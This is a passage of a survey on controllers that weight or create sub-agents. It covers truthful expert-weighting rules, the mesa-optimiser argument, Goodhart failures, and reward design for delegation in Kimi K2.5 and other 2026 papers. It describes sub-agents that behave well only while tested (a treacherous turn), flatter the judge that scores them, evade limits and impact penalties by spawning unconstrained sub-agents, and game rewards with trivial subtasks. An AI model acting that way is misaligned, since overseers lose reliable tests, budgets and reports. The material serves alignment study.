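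Not every owner uses a loss that rewards honest reports. The polling site FiveThirtyEight, for example, relied mainly on absolute loss to rate pollsters. Suppose one expert puts the chance of rain at 0.49 and another is certain of rain. Their average belief is about 0.75, but the first expert minimizes its expected absolute loss by reporting 0, so a controller that weights the two reports equally gets 0.5.

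In the worst case, a controller that always follows the side with more weight loses about four times as much as an expert's true beliefs would have lost. For example, suppose one expert always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the controller is wrong in all 10,000 rounds. One of the experts must have been wrong in no more than 5,000 rounds. That expert may have been almost undecided each time it was wrong, so its true beliefs would have lost only about 2,500, compared with the controller's 10,000.

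Roughgarden and Schrijvers compare the controller's absolute loss with that of the best expert's true beliefs over a long run:

| How the controller decides | Honest experts | Experts that maximise their weight |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the side with more weight | At most 2 times | Up to at least 4 times with the standard update; at most 3.41 times with a truthful one |
| Chooses at random by weight | About the same loss | At most 2.62 times with a truthful update |

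They also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no method can lower the ratio to the level possible with honest experts. Truthful methods fall short because the rule that draws out honest forecasts differs from the loss the owner cares about. Suppose one expert always reports 0.5, while another reports only 0 or 1 and is right half the time. Both have an average absolute loss of 0.5. Under squared loss, however, the first averages 0.25 and the second 0.5, so the first gains weight although it has given no information. If it then becomes confident and wrong, the controller follows it for many rounds. In simulations, the truthful methods still did much better than the standard one, so the worst case may overstate their disadvantage.

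A proper scoring rule gives an expert a reason to report its belief, but it doesn't make the belief correct. Kaddour and colleagues' agents forecast a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Even if those forecasts were honest, their average squared loss would be about 0.47, compared with 0.17 for an accurate forecast of 22%.

### When experts compete for a share

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each expert wants a larger share of the total weight, since no expert gains influence if every weight doubles. Squared loss is then no longer enough to keep experts honest, because an expert's share also depends on how much the others lose.

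In their example, one expert believes the probability of rain is 0.5, while all the others forecast no rain with certainty. If it rains, the others lose weight, so any weight the first expert keeps becomes a larger share of the total. This expert therefore benefits from forecasting more than 0.5, which lets it keep more weight when it rains. With three experts and η = 0.5, its best forecast is about 0.53. The gain is less than 0.02 percentage points of the total weight, so in this case the flaw matters more for the proof than in practice.

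Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive with a method called Weighted-Score Update:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − average loss)].

The average weights each expert's loss by its share. If two experts each have a share of 0.5 and lose 0.09 and 0.49, the average is 0.29, and with η = 0.1 their new shares are 0.51 and 0.49. The shares always add up to 1 without rescaling, much as payments between agents in the Hayek machine neither created nor destroyed money. An expert's new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, so under squared loss it maximises its expected share by reporting honestly.

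The regret is at most 2√(T ln K) for K experts. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 300, the same as the classical limit for honest experts. Under squared loss, though, this guarantee is weaker than the one available when experts are already honest, because a controller that averages honest forecasts can keep its regret to the order of ln K, however many rounds there are. On data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, Freeman and colleagues' method did worse than the best standard method, though its regret was almost identical to that of another standard method.

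If the controller sees only the forecast of the expert it chooses, their regret guarantee weakens to order T^(2/3). *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) shows that no choice of settings can improve this algorithm's worst case, and proposes other truthful algorithms whose regret grows as √T.

All these results assume that experts look only one round ahead. Suppose two experts compete under Weighted-Score Update, and one expects to do better than its rival in the next round. How much its share grows in that round depends on share × (1 − share), so large swings in its share now reduce its expected gain later. The size of a swing depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. The expert can therefore benefit by moving its forecast slightly towards its rival's, even though honesty would maximise its share after the current round.

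Freeman and colleagues identified an algorithm, ELF-X, that keeps forward-looking experts honest, but they showed only in simulations that its average regret shrinks over time. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses how to combine exact honesty from such experts with a proof that average regret approaches zero.

### Promises that the controller must test

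Components that recommend decisions raise a further problem, because the controller learns what a recommendation is worth only if it follows it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider components that each recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1. The controller picks an option and gives its own estimate of the reward. It is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

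- Over the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a component keeps promising more than the controller's estimate, the controller keeps testing it by following its recommendations. It can go on rejecting the component only if the total shortfall in these tests, promised minus actual reward, grows without limit.

The main theorem is that the controller eventually earns, on average, at least as much as any component in its pool promises, provided that the component keeps its promises. If a component's total shortfall stays limited, the second condition allows it to promise more than the controller's estimate only a finite number of times. After that, the estimate is at least as high as the promise, and the first condition ensures that average rewards match the estimates. The controller doesn't need to understand how the component works or calculate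 the best decision itself.

An auction like Hayek's can meet both conditions. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual one, and no component can promise more than it owns. Unlike Hayek's agents, each component also receives a small allowance in each round, so it can always eventually afford another test. Each component's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the total paid to the whole pool per round must shrink towards zero.

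For instance, the component in position i on a list could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over 10,000 rounds, the pool would receive about 16 in total. Since no component can go into debt, promises could exceed rewards by no more than that, an average of 0.0016 per round. The first condition therefore takes effect quickly.

The second can take much longer. To get work while A promises 0.6, B would have to promise slightly more, say 0.61, and lose 0.21 on each of its 100 practice tasks, or 21 in total. Even at the top of the list, B would need more than 700 million rounds to receive that much. If the allowance shrank as 1/√n instead of 1/n, B would receive it in about 130 rounds, but promises could then exceed rewards by about 330 over 10,000 rounds. The theorem holds for both schedules because it concerns only the long run. One agent population from 2025–2026 avoids the wait by letting every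 newcomer win one auction, but a single task would give no information about B's later performance.

B would do even worse if it honestly promised only the 0.4 it could deliver while practising. It would never promise more than A, so the controller would never have to test it. The controller could then forfeit the 2,950 and still satisfy the theorem, because B never made the promise of 0.9 that it could have kept later. The criterion compares each promise with the reward from the same decision, so it doesn't count the higher rewards that practice brings in later rounds.

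The theorem also does not make the tests safe. To show that an ambitious component's promises are false, the controller has to keep following its recommendations, and a single recommendation with permanent consequences could do harm that the component's lost money cannot make up for.

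## 2018–2026: The worry that selection produces sub-agents with aims of their own

The proofs about misreporting experts simply assume that experts want influence. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, worry that selection could also produce components with aims that nobody gave them. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also published, makes the argument in roughly four steps:

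1. People who can't design every part of a system have to search for parts that score well.
2. If the search is powerful enough, it may find a part that itself plans towards an objective.
3. That objective only has to produce good scores in the cases the search tests, so it can differ from the objective of the whole system.
4. In other cases, the part may pursue its own objective at the system's expense.

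The first step describes ordinary practice, since it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the system itself. For the next two steps, Demski and Garrabrant's only real example is evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced people, who plan and want many other things. The example shows that selection can produce agents with aims of their own. But evolution had billions of years and no designer to check the results, so it is weak evidence of how often a controller's search would do the same.

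Demski and Garrabrant think sub-agents created on purpose may be an easier case. They imagine a house-building agent that creates a sub-agent for the stairs. If the sub-agent pursued only stairs, it might leave no room for a kitchen. But giving it the full aim of building a good house would put a second house-builder inside the first. It needs a smaller goal that still depends on the larger one. If designers knew how to assign such goals reliably, an orchestrator could put them in its instructions. A sub-agent that comes out of a search is harder because nobody wrote down its goal. Language-model sub-agents combine the two cases, since the orchestrator writes the task but training has already shaped how the model carries it out.

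### Mesa-optimisers and the limits of testing

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a longer paper that includes the same argument, calls the original search the base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser is a part found by that search that runs a search of its own, whether or not the designers wanted one. A rule in a classifier system isn't a mesa-optimiser, because it only matches a condition and acts. A chess program found by a search would be one if it compared possible moves before choosing. For a detailed account, *Embedded Agency* refers readers to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and others, 2019).

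A mesa-optimiser has to solve an easier problem than the base optimiser does, since repeating the same search would gain nothing. Demski and Garrabrant therefore expect its objective to resemble a good rule of thumb. For example, a search for something that makes pizza might find a mesa-optimiser that aims to knead dough and chop ingredients. Their guess is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

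The most worrying mesa-optimiser is one that detects the selection process. It could score well only to stay in use, then change its behaviour once testing ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn.

Ordinary testing can't rule out that a sub-agent has aims of its own. If a sub-agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. But this calculation assumes that the sub-agent behaves the same way after the test. Designers could simulate the end of testing many times to see whether its behavior changes. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would work well, because training mostly ensures good average performance, and a single failure at a critical moment barely changes the average.

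They also give a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose a controller needs a program that always prints 1, and it can see the output but can't understand the code. Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time before printing 0. Let BB(L) be the longest such run. To be certain of a program of length L, the controller would have to watch it for at least that long. BB(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no computable rule for how long to test is safe for programs of every length. Allowing only fast programs doesn't help, because a slightly longer program can run much longer before it fails.

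This result concerns complete certainty about arbitrary code. A controller that can inspect a component, or limit the damage from one failure, doesn't need that much certainty.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Selecting for a score can also fail when no component has aims of its own. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways Goodhart's law operates.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score partly reflects luck. Suppose a controller tests 100 candidate sub-agents on 30 tasks each. Their true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds an error of about 9 points to each measurement. The top scorer will typically have a measured rate of about 86% but a true rate of only about 66%. A controller given the average, the standard deviation and the size of the error can correct the score by keeping only 5²/(5² + 9²), or about 24%, of the candidate's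 lead over the average.

In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal. For example, a controller might notice that sub-agents that finish early usually succeed, because easy tasks take less time. If it then gave its sub-agents shorter deadlines, more of them would finish early, but the number that succeed wouldn't rise.

Extremal Goodhart happens when strong selection picks candidates unlike those for which the score was a good measure. For example, among ordinary sub-agents, the ones that use fewer tokens may be more competent. But a controller that kept selecting for low token use would eventually select a sub-agent that returned an answer without doing the work.

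One proposed remedy, quantilisation, limits how hard the controller selects by having it pick at random from the top fraction f of candidates from a trusted source. If scores for that source's candidates are wrong by c on average, the expected error for the chosen candidate is at most c/f, because at worst all the error lies in the top fraction. With an average error of half a point, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected error to 5 points, while choosing from the top 1% allows up to 50. The method requires a trusted source, and nothing in it leads the controller to build the same caution into the agents it creates.

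In adversarial Goodhart, a component manipulates the score. For example, a sub-agent might recognise the model that judges its reports and add sentences that the model tends to reward. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large, rich search space is bound to contain candidates with such strategies, even if no outside opponent put them there.

They suggest that as selection gets stronger, regressional failures tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones. This is a rough generalisation that hasn't been measured, and EURISKO's H59 is a partial exception, because it appeared early and could already edit the credit records. How soon a component games a score therefore depends on what it can access as well as on how strong the selection is.

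### Do the parts need long-term goals?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* that the argument seems to assume that the parts have long-term goals. When Shah writes a post, he tries to make it good, but he doesn't recheck every word or make every sentence as informative as possible. A part could similarly pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or only by familiar methods.

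Many current sub-agents fit this description. As the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes on his blog, each usually starts with a fresh context and solves a single problem, so it has little opportunity to pursue a plan across tasks.

But selection can favour score-seeking even if no component intends it, as it did with H59. If a controller creates new sub-agents by varying the prompts of its best scorers, and flattering reports score better, later sub-agents will flatter the judge more, even though each one stops after a single task. Cases like H59 are good evidence that selection can produce gaming, but they don't show that it produces sub-agents that wait for a chance to act against the system.

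Garrabrant was cautious about the more dramatic versions of this worry. When a reader asked how a part that makes predictions could become too powerful, he described one that gives up some accuracy to gain control, then uses that control to make the world more predictable. He called this "pretty unrealistic" and thought a part was much more likely to go off in a random direction than to optimise exactly what its designers had specified.

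Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that engineers can often limit what a part is able to affect. One of his models only chose which items to show a user. He argued that even a superhuman system restricted to that choice couldn't do much harm. This restriction works well for a recommender, but less well for a sub-agent that has to edit files and run programs. David Manheim replied that limited intelligence doesn't remove the problem, because even a simple part can optimise the wrong thing if the whole system can't convey everything that matters.

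A designer could also avoid creating agents by searching over staircase designs. *Embedded Agency* replies that powerful mesa-optimisers would still have a reason to become agents, because acting in the world helps with many objectives. That reply applies only if the search has already found a powerful optimiser, and a program that ranks staircase designs by cost and strength may never contain one.

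Training might also produce several agent-like modules inside a single network, with no controller creating them. *Selection processes for subagents* (Kidd, 2022) lists five pressures that could favour this, including a need for speed. An animal that may have to fight or flee, but won't know which until it has judged the predator, could prepare both plans in parallel. Kidd suggests testing this in a neural network by revealing the deciding fact only to the last layer and checking whether the earlier layers contain separate planners. He reports no results, and he considers it unsettled whether even human brains contain sub-agents.

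### Credit requires a model of causes

A controller could avoid some of these errors if it knew what each part had contributed. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) argues that this generally requires a model of what caused what. A company with low profits, for example, can't tell from profits alone whom to promote or dismiss. It has to know whether sales fell or production costs rose, how product quality affects sales, and whether the wider economy was to blame.

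The same difficulty arises with two sub-agents. Suppose A and B succeed together on 60% of tasks, while A alone would succeed on 50% and B alone on 20%. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages what each adds when it joins first and when it joins second. A adds 50 points if first and 40 if second, so it gets 45. B adds 20 or 10, so it gets 15. But a controller that has only run them together has measured only the 60%. If its model estimated B's solo rate at 40% instead of 20%, A would get 35 points and B would get 25. With ten components, the controller would have to measure or estimate the results of 1,023 possible teams.

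The model has to be learned too, and Demski argues that learning to predict is easier than learning to act. The outcome of a wrong forecast shows what the right forecast would have been, but the result of an action doesn't show what the alternatives would have produced. Many systems therefore learn a predictor and use it to judge actions. In actor-critic learning, for example, a component called the critic predicts total future reward, and an action gets credit if the prediction rises afterwards.

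Credit then depends on the critic. If the parts that act can influence it, they may gain credit by making its predictions too optimistic. Demski concludes that the critic seems to need protection from the rest of the system, much as Lenat had to protect some of EURISKO's code. But the critic also has to focus on what matters and use a reasonable amount of computing time, and letting the rest of the system influence those choices weakens the protection.

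Demski calls the essay "slightly crazy", marks its later claims as conjecture and discusses possible exceptions. Policy-gradient methods, for example, credit a reward to every action that came before it. The resulting errors can average out without a detailed model of causes, but he thinks this probably requires similar situations to recur many times.

Another method, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, keeps a change to the system only if the average reward since the change is at least as high as the lifetime average. Demski points out that this fails when rewards steadily decline. Suppose a controller's success rate has fallen evenly from 80% to 60% because its tasks have become harder, so its lifetime average is about 70%. A new component that raises the rate to 65% is useful, but the controller would remove it.

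### Acting through a new agent

A measure can also miss what an agent causes through another agent. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Stuart Armstrong points out that a limit on one agent may not bind the agents it creates. An agent with limited computing time could use it to create another agent with the same goal and no limit. Switching off the first agent would then achieve little. On a smaller scale, an orchestrator whose budget covers only its own tokens can use less of that budget by creating sub-agents to do the work.

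Armstrong later applied this to penalties meant to stop an AI from changing the world too much, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A simplified penalty might compare the world at the end of each hour with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing during that hour. If creating a sub-agent changes the world by 1 unit, and the sub-agent then changes it by 10 units an hour for 100 hours, the first agent's total penalty is 1 for 1,001 units of change. The first agent does nothing during those 100 hours, so the sub-agent's changes would have happened anyway and add nothing to the penalty.

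The designer could count all the changes by comparing the world with one in which the first agent had never acted. The designer could also penalize the agent, when it creates the sub-agent, for everything the sub-agent will do, but somebody would have to predict those actions.

Banning sub-agents would require defining what counts as one. Armstrong asks whether a corporation, an employee or a set of programs on different computers would qualify. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he adds that any imperfect definition gives the agent a reason to build something that falls just outside it.

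Armstrong then tries to define sub-agents by the information they process. In his example, a robot must fetch a paperclip from behind one of 100 doors, and an announcement gives the right door after the robot's maker has gone to sleep. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that uses the announcement always succeeds. The difference in results shows how much information the robot processes. He thinks this approach will probably fail without further ideas.

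The loophole exists in any measure that leaves out the effects of new agents. An agent may not use it, however, because it would have to find the loophole and be able to build a capable successor. If building one takes training, the first agent faces its own alignment problem. The remedy is also fairly simple in an ordinary software framework, because the framework creates every sub-agent and can count its effects against the agent that requested it. The Hayek machine similarly judged creators by the combined wealth of themselves and their descendants. The remedy is harder to apply when an agent can start programs or hire people without the framework recording it.

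### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as corporations made of departments. He calls the whole a superagent, and treats a group as one when attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it does. This is often true of companies but usually not of random crowds.

Kulveit wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. If it modeled employees as agents but their joint decision only as a contract, it couldn't be applied again to a group of companies. He also wants it to represent goals and beliefs, and to describe conflicts between levels, such as when a superagent gains power and leaves its sub-agents worse off. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict from war and board games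 but had no common mathematics for it. He likes active inference, which describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs, but doesn't claim to have a finished theory.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* considers systems that don't prefer either of two outcomes to the other. A committee can behave this way if each member can veto changes. When one member values speed and another values accuracy, the committee will refuse to trade either for the other. A single score for each outcome would explain both refusals only if the outcomes tied exactly. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* asks which kinds of agent will be favoured by evolution, training or economic competition. Designers of meta-controllers face a similar question.

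A reader asked Kulveit whether the alignment of the agent at the top was still the main question. He replied that a superagent isn't necessarily more powerful than the agents that make it up. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a weak superagent made of students. Another objection was that researchers usually understand complex systems by combining several tools, so searching for one formal theory might be a distraction. Until someone produces the theory, neither side has much evidence about how useful it would be.

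A related argument in 2026 concerned how tightly an agent should manage the sub-agents it creates. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and creates a sub-agent to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the agent decides to have tea instead, a sub-agent that kept pursuing coffee would get in the way. To prevent this, the agent can manage the sub-agent by limiting its task, monitoring it, penalising disobedience and keeping a way to switch it off. Or it can select sub-agents that are honest, open and willing to accept correction, and leave them free to act.

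The argument for trusting sub-agents is that close management weakens them, because rules that block a few harmful actions also block many useful ones. If so, loosely managed AI systems might outcompete closely managed ones, whether or not they were trustworthy. The claim about weakness rests on personal observation and the common advice against micromanaging people, and the claim about competition is conjecture. Selecting for trust also requires a test of trustworthiness, and a sub-agent that behaved well only during the test would pass.

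## 2025–2026: Training a controller by reward to create sub-agents

A controller can also learn by trial and error when to delegate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a controller this way together with sub-policies, which are small programs that each take over for a while, for example to walk to a door. The program in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) learned both what each sub-policy did and when it ended. The hierarchy tended to disappear, because either the sub-policies shrank to single steps, so that the controller was in effect choosing every action, or one sub-policy took over the whole task. Task reward alone did not discourage this, since a controller that chooses afresh at every step can do at least as well as one that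 commits to a sub-policy. *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb and colleagues, 2018) therefore penalized the controller for switching, which made longer sub-policies worthwhile.

Language models that learn to delegate can collapse too, usually by doing all the work themselves. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes countering this with a temporary reward for creating sub-agents.

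### How Kimi K2.5 learns to delegate

K2.5's orchestrator has ordinary tools, such as web search, and two for managing sub-agents. One creates a sub-agent from a name and a written description of its role, and the other gives a task to an existing sub-agent. Several sub-agents can work at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes. Because creating a sub-agent is an action like running a search, training can make it more or less likely.

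Only the orchestrator is trained. The sub-agents run on frozen copies of the model from earlier in training, and the training procedure treats their reports as outside information, like search results. Moonshot says it does this because training the orchestrator and sub-agents together is unstable and makes credit harder to assign.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × creation + λ₂ × completion + result,

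where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designers choose. The result term measures how well the system solved the whole task.

The creation term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on working alone. Training runs each problem several times and reinforces what the better runs did. Suppose the model delegates in 2% of runs and tries each problem eight times. For about 85% of problems, none of the eight runs will delegate, so comparing them can't show whether delegating helps. Early attempts to delegate are also likely to be clumsy. A controller that judged them by their first results would drop them, as it would any component that needs practice.

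An orchestrator can earn the reward for creating sub-agents by creating many of them without dividing the work usefully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The completion term is meant to prevent this by rewarding the subtasks that sub-agents finish. The weights on the creation and completion terms both shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the result.

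*Kimi K2.5* doesn't give the weights, the schedule for reducing them or an exact test of completion. It also reports no experiment with either term removed, so nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much each one helped.

### Can trivial subtasks earn the completion reward?

A made-up example shows what the completion term does and doesn't prevent. Suppose the creation and completion terms each have a weight of 0.2, any run that creates sub-agents earns the full creation reward, and completion is the share of subtasks finished. Working alone, the orchestrator solves 50% of problems. When it first tries to divide the work, it solves only 40%, and its sub-agents finish 80% of their subtasks.

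| What the orchestrator does | Creation | Completion | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divides the work clumsily | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Works alone, but gives sub-agents impossible subtasks | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Works alone, but gives sub-agents trivial subtasks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Without the completion term, an orchestrator would earn 0.70 for assigning impossible subtasks and only 0.60 for actually dividing the work. With the term, dividing the work earns more. But the term adds even more reward for trivial subtasks, which sub-agents always finish, so an orchestrator could exploit it by assigning those.

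When the two weights reach zero, trivial subtasks no longer earn extra reward, but the outcome may still be poor. An orchestrator that assigned only trivial subtasks throughout the bonus period hasn't practiced dividing the work. It may still succeed on only 40% of problems when it tries, and would then go back to working alone.

Moonshot's choice of training problems probably does much to prevent this. The problems involve searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading many files, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within the step limits. If working alone succeeded on only 10% of problems, the trivial strategy in the example would earn 0.50, well below the 0.76 for dividing the work. This incentive to divide the work remains after the bonuses end. However, an orchestrator trained mostly on problems like these may also delegate when one agent would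 do.

One of Moonshot's demonstrations shows how hard it is to define a trivial subtask. The system received 32 videos of a computer game, 24 hours in all, and created a sub-agent to analyse each one. It later created nine more to cut short clips. In the published example, the orchestrator's instructions already contained the command for cutting the clip, so the sub-agent had little to do but run it. A completion rate would count cutting a clip the same as analysing a whole video. Cutting the clips in parallel may still have saved time, though, and one demonstration can't show how common such subtasks are.

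### Counting critical steps

Moonshot limits how long a run may take by counting critical steps. A run consists of stages, in each of which the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents. The count is

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent).

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then takes two more steps to write the answer. The run has 1 + 30 + 2 = 33 critical steps, while the same work in series would take 55.

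| Steps taken by the sub-agents | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 30 | 33 | 55 |
| 10, 12, 15, 15 (longest job split in half) | 18 | 55 |
| 10, 12, 20, 20 (split, but both halves repeat some reading) | 23 | 65 |
| 10, 12, 30, plus idle sub-agents | 33 | 55 |
| 10, 12, 30, 30 (longest job done twice) | 33 | 85 |

The measure rewards an orchestrator for splitting the longest job, because that shortens the wait. Sub-agents that sit idle or repeat another's work don't affect the measure, so the limit on critical steps can't stop an orchestrator from creating useless sub-agents to earn the creation reward.

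Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, also divide total steps by critical steps to get a "speedup". In the example, this is 55/33, or about 1.7. Doing the longest job twice in parallel raises it to 85/33, or about 2.6, although the answer arrives no sooner. They warn that redundant sub-agents can inflate the ratio, so they report it alongside accuracy, critical steps and total tokens. Neither critical steps nor the speedup measures elapsed time, since one slow web page can take longer than ten quick searches.

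### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared K2.5 working alone with the same model directing sub-agents, a setup it calls Agent Swarm.

| Test | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, when the single agent may discard its history | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts into a table) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test for swarms | 41.6 | 58.3 |

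The first row probably overstates the swarm's advantage. In that comparison, the single agent failed automatically whenever its history exceeded the model's 256,000-token limit. When Moonshot let it discard the history and continue, the gap shrank from 17.8 points to 3.5. Sub-agents avoid this problem because each keeps its own history and returns only a summary, but discarding the history is much simpler and closed about 80% of the gap. The BrowseComp scores also come from single runs. With 1,266 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the remaining gain is probably real but could be quite small.

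The WideSearch result is more reliable because it averages four runs. The swarm also reached a given score there 3 to 4.5 times faster, though it may have done far more work. On BrowseComp, each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps and the orchestrator another 15, and *Kimi K2.5* doesn't report how many tokens the swarm used in total. The gain on Moonshot's own test is the weakest evidence, because Moonshot designed its tasks to favour parallel work.

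Only Moonshot has reported these results. Zhang writes that the next version, K2.6, raised the maximum number of sub-agents from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of coordinated steps from 1,500 to 4,000, but notes that these are the company's figures and nobody has independently reproduced them. A higher maximum doesn't show that the orchestrator uses the extra sub-agents well. K2.6 also added a preview of coordination between agents from different vendors.

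### Clones that learn together

Other designs do not reward the controller for creating sub-agents. *General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model with four billion parameters to call copies of itself. The original, or root, writes a subtask for each clone and combines the answers. Root and clones share weights, so both learn from every run.

A correct answer earns 1, and long outputs reduce the reward. The root can lose up to 0.3:

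penalty = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(tokens − 512)/256)),

for any output above 512 tokens. An output of 768 tokens costs 0.19. Clones can cost up to another 0.2, but only the longest one counts. As with critical steps, extra clones add nothing to this part of the penalty if they are short.

Early in training, the root in two runs created as many clones as it could. To calculate (a + b) × c + d − e + f, it gave one clone a + b, the next (a + b) × c, and so on up to the whole expression, so each clone repeated the work of the ones before it. The last two ran out of tokens. Because their answers were unusable, the root took the third clone's result and created one more clone to finish the calculation. The redundant clones disappeared as training continued, so this reward could correct wasteful delegation even though it did not penalize the number of clones.

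Assigning credit to the clones was harder. If every clone receives the same reward as the root, a clone that produces gibberish is rewarded whenever the root succeeds anyway. Li and colleagues ran this version eight times. In five runs, the model ended up worse than before training and lost its ability to call tools. The other three runs were very unstable.

They then tried three filters, with four runs each. The simplest let a clone learn from a run only if the clone returned a readable answer, and its best run reached an accuracy of 0.86 on arithmetic problems. The second gave the clone's output a graded score and reached 0.73. The third gave credit only if the clone's answer appeared in the root's final reasoning. It seems closest to measuring what the clone contributed, but it reached only 0.40, because the root sometimes wrote the same thing by coincidence. These are the best of four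 runs, not averages, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

After training on a mixture of mathematics problems, the model improved its accuracy on arithmetic from 0.68 to 0.83 and used about 16% fewer tokens. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy stayed at 0.47 but its token use fell by more than half. Li and colleagues also report gains on questions that require combining several documents, from 0.35 to 0.51 on one benchmark. In those tests they forced the model to create clones, so the gains don't show that it had learned when to create them.

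### Rewarding only the final answer

Wu and colleagues reward only a correct final answer, with no bonus for delegating and no penalty for steps or tokens. The main agent and its sub-agents share one model, which is trained in both roles. If only the main agent were trained, Wu and colleagues argue, the sub-agents could never adapt to the tasks they receive. And if the updated model were then used in both roles, the main agent would be working with different sub-agents from those it had practised with.

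For each question, the procedure makes four complete runs and scores each by subtracting the average reward from its own. If only one run succeeds, it scores +0.75 and the others score −0.25 each, before rescaling. Positive scores make a run's actions more likely, and negative scores make them less likely. Giving every sub-agent the score of its run would punish a good report in a failed run and reinforce a misleading one in a successful run.

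Another language model, the judge, therefore labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. It is given the correct answer and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not whether the run succeeded. A helpful report in a failed run gets 0 instead of −0.25, and a harmful report in a successful run gets 0 instead of +0.75. Neutral reports keep their run's score. The judge can't raise a score above 0, which limits what a sub-agent could gain from a favourable label. But a report that only looks helpful still avoids the penalty when the run fails, so over many updates training could favour whatever this judge labels helpful.

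On BrowseComp, the four versions performed as follows:

| Training | Correct answers | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Copying example runs | 72.50% | 403 |
| Then reinforcement learning with frozen sub-agents | 70.39% | 422 |
| Then reinforcement learning with equal credit | 71.00% | 323 |
| Then reinforcement learning with judged reports | 73.49% | 244 |

The version with frozen sub-agents, which resembles K2.5's setup, did slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. It doesn't fully test Moonshot's method, though, because it left out the creation and completion rewards.

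The differences in accuracy are also small. With 1,266 questions, the standard error of each difference is about 1.8 points if the scores are independent, and the judged version beat its starting point by only 1.0 point. Using the same questions for every version may reduce that error, but the gain is still weak evidence that accuracy improved. Critical steps fell much more, from 403 to 244. After 30 updates, the judged version used about 132 critical steps on its training questions, compared with 226 for the equal-credit version, while both answered about 55% correctly. Judging the reports seems to have saved steps without changing accuracy much.

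The reward does not penalize steps, so it does not keep their number low. After about 50 updates, critical steps began to rise faster without a lasting gain in accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that designers should choose a saved version based on both accuracy and critical steps, rather than taking the last one.

Most of the model's improvement at using sub-agents on BrowseComp came from imitating example runs, before reinforcement learning. The original model answered 58.0% of questions correctly with sub-agents and 59.0% without them, so delegation didn't help it. Imitation raised the score with sub-agents to 72.5%. After all the training, the model scored 73.5% with sub-agents and 66.5% without them.

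### Paying for parallel calls

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) rewards parallel work directly and doesn't phase the reward out. Its four-billion-parameter orchestrator, ParaManager, chooses from a fixed set of roles, such as critic or programmer, rather than defining new kinds of sub-agent. It assigns one of three larger models to the role and writes the subtask. It can make up to four calls at once in each of 12 rounds.

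ParaManager's reward is the sum of four terms, each worth at most 1, for answer correctness, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity term requires an average of at least 1.25 calls per round, and the other half requires at least three different tools. The efficiency term rewards staying within budgets for tokens and tool use.

The reward therefore weights diversity as much as correctness. A correct answer from a single call can score 3, with 1 each for the answer, format and efficiency. A wrong answer after varied and parallel calls can also score 3. The parallel target is easy to meet, since five calls in four rounds are enough, and the diversity term does not depend on whether the extra call was useful.

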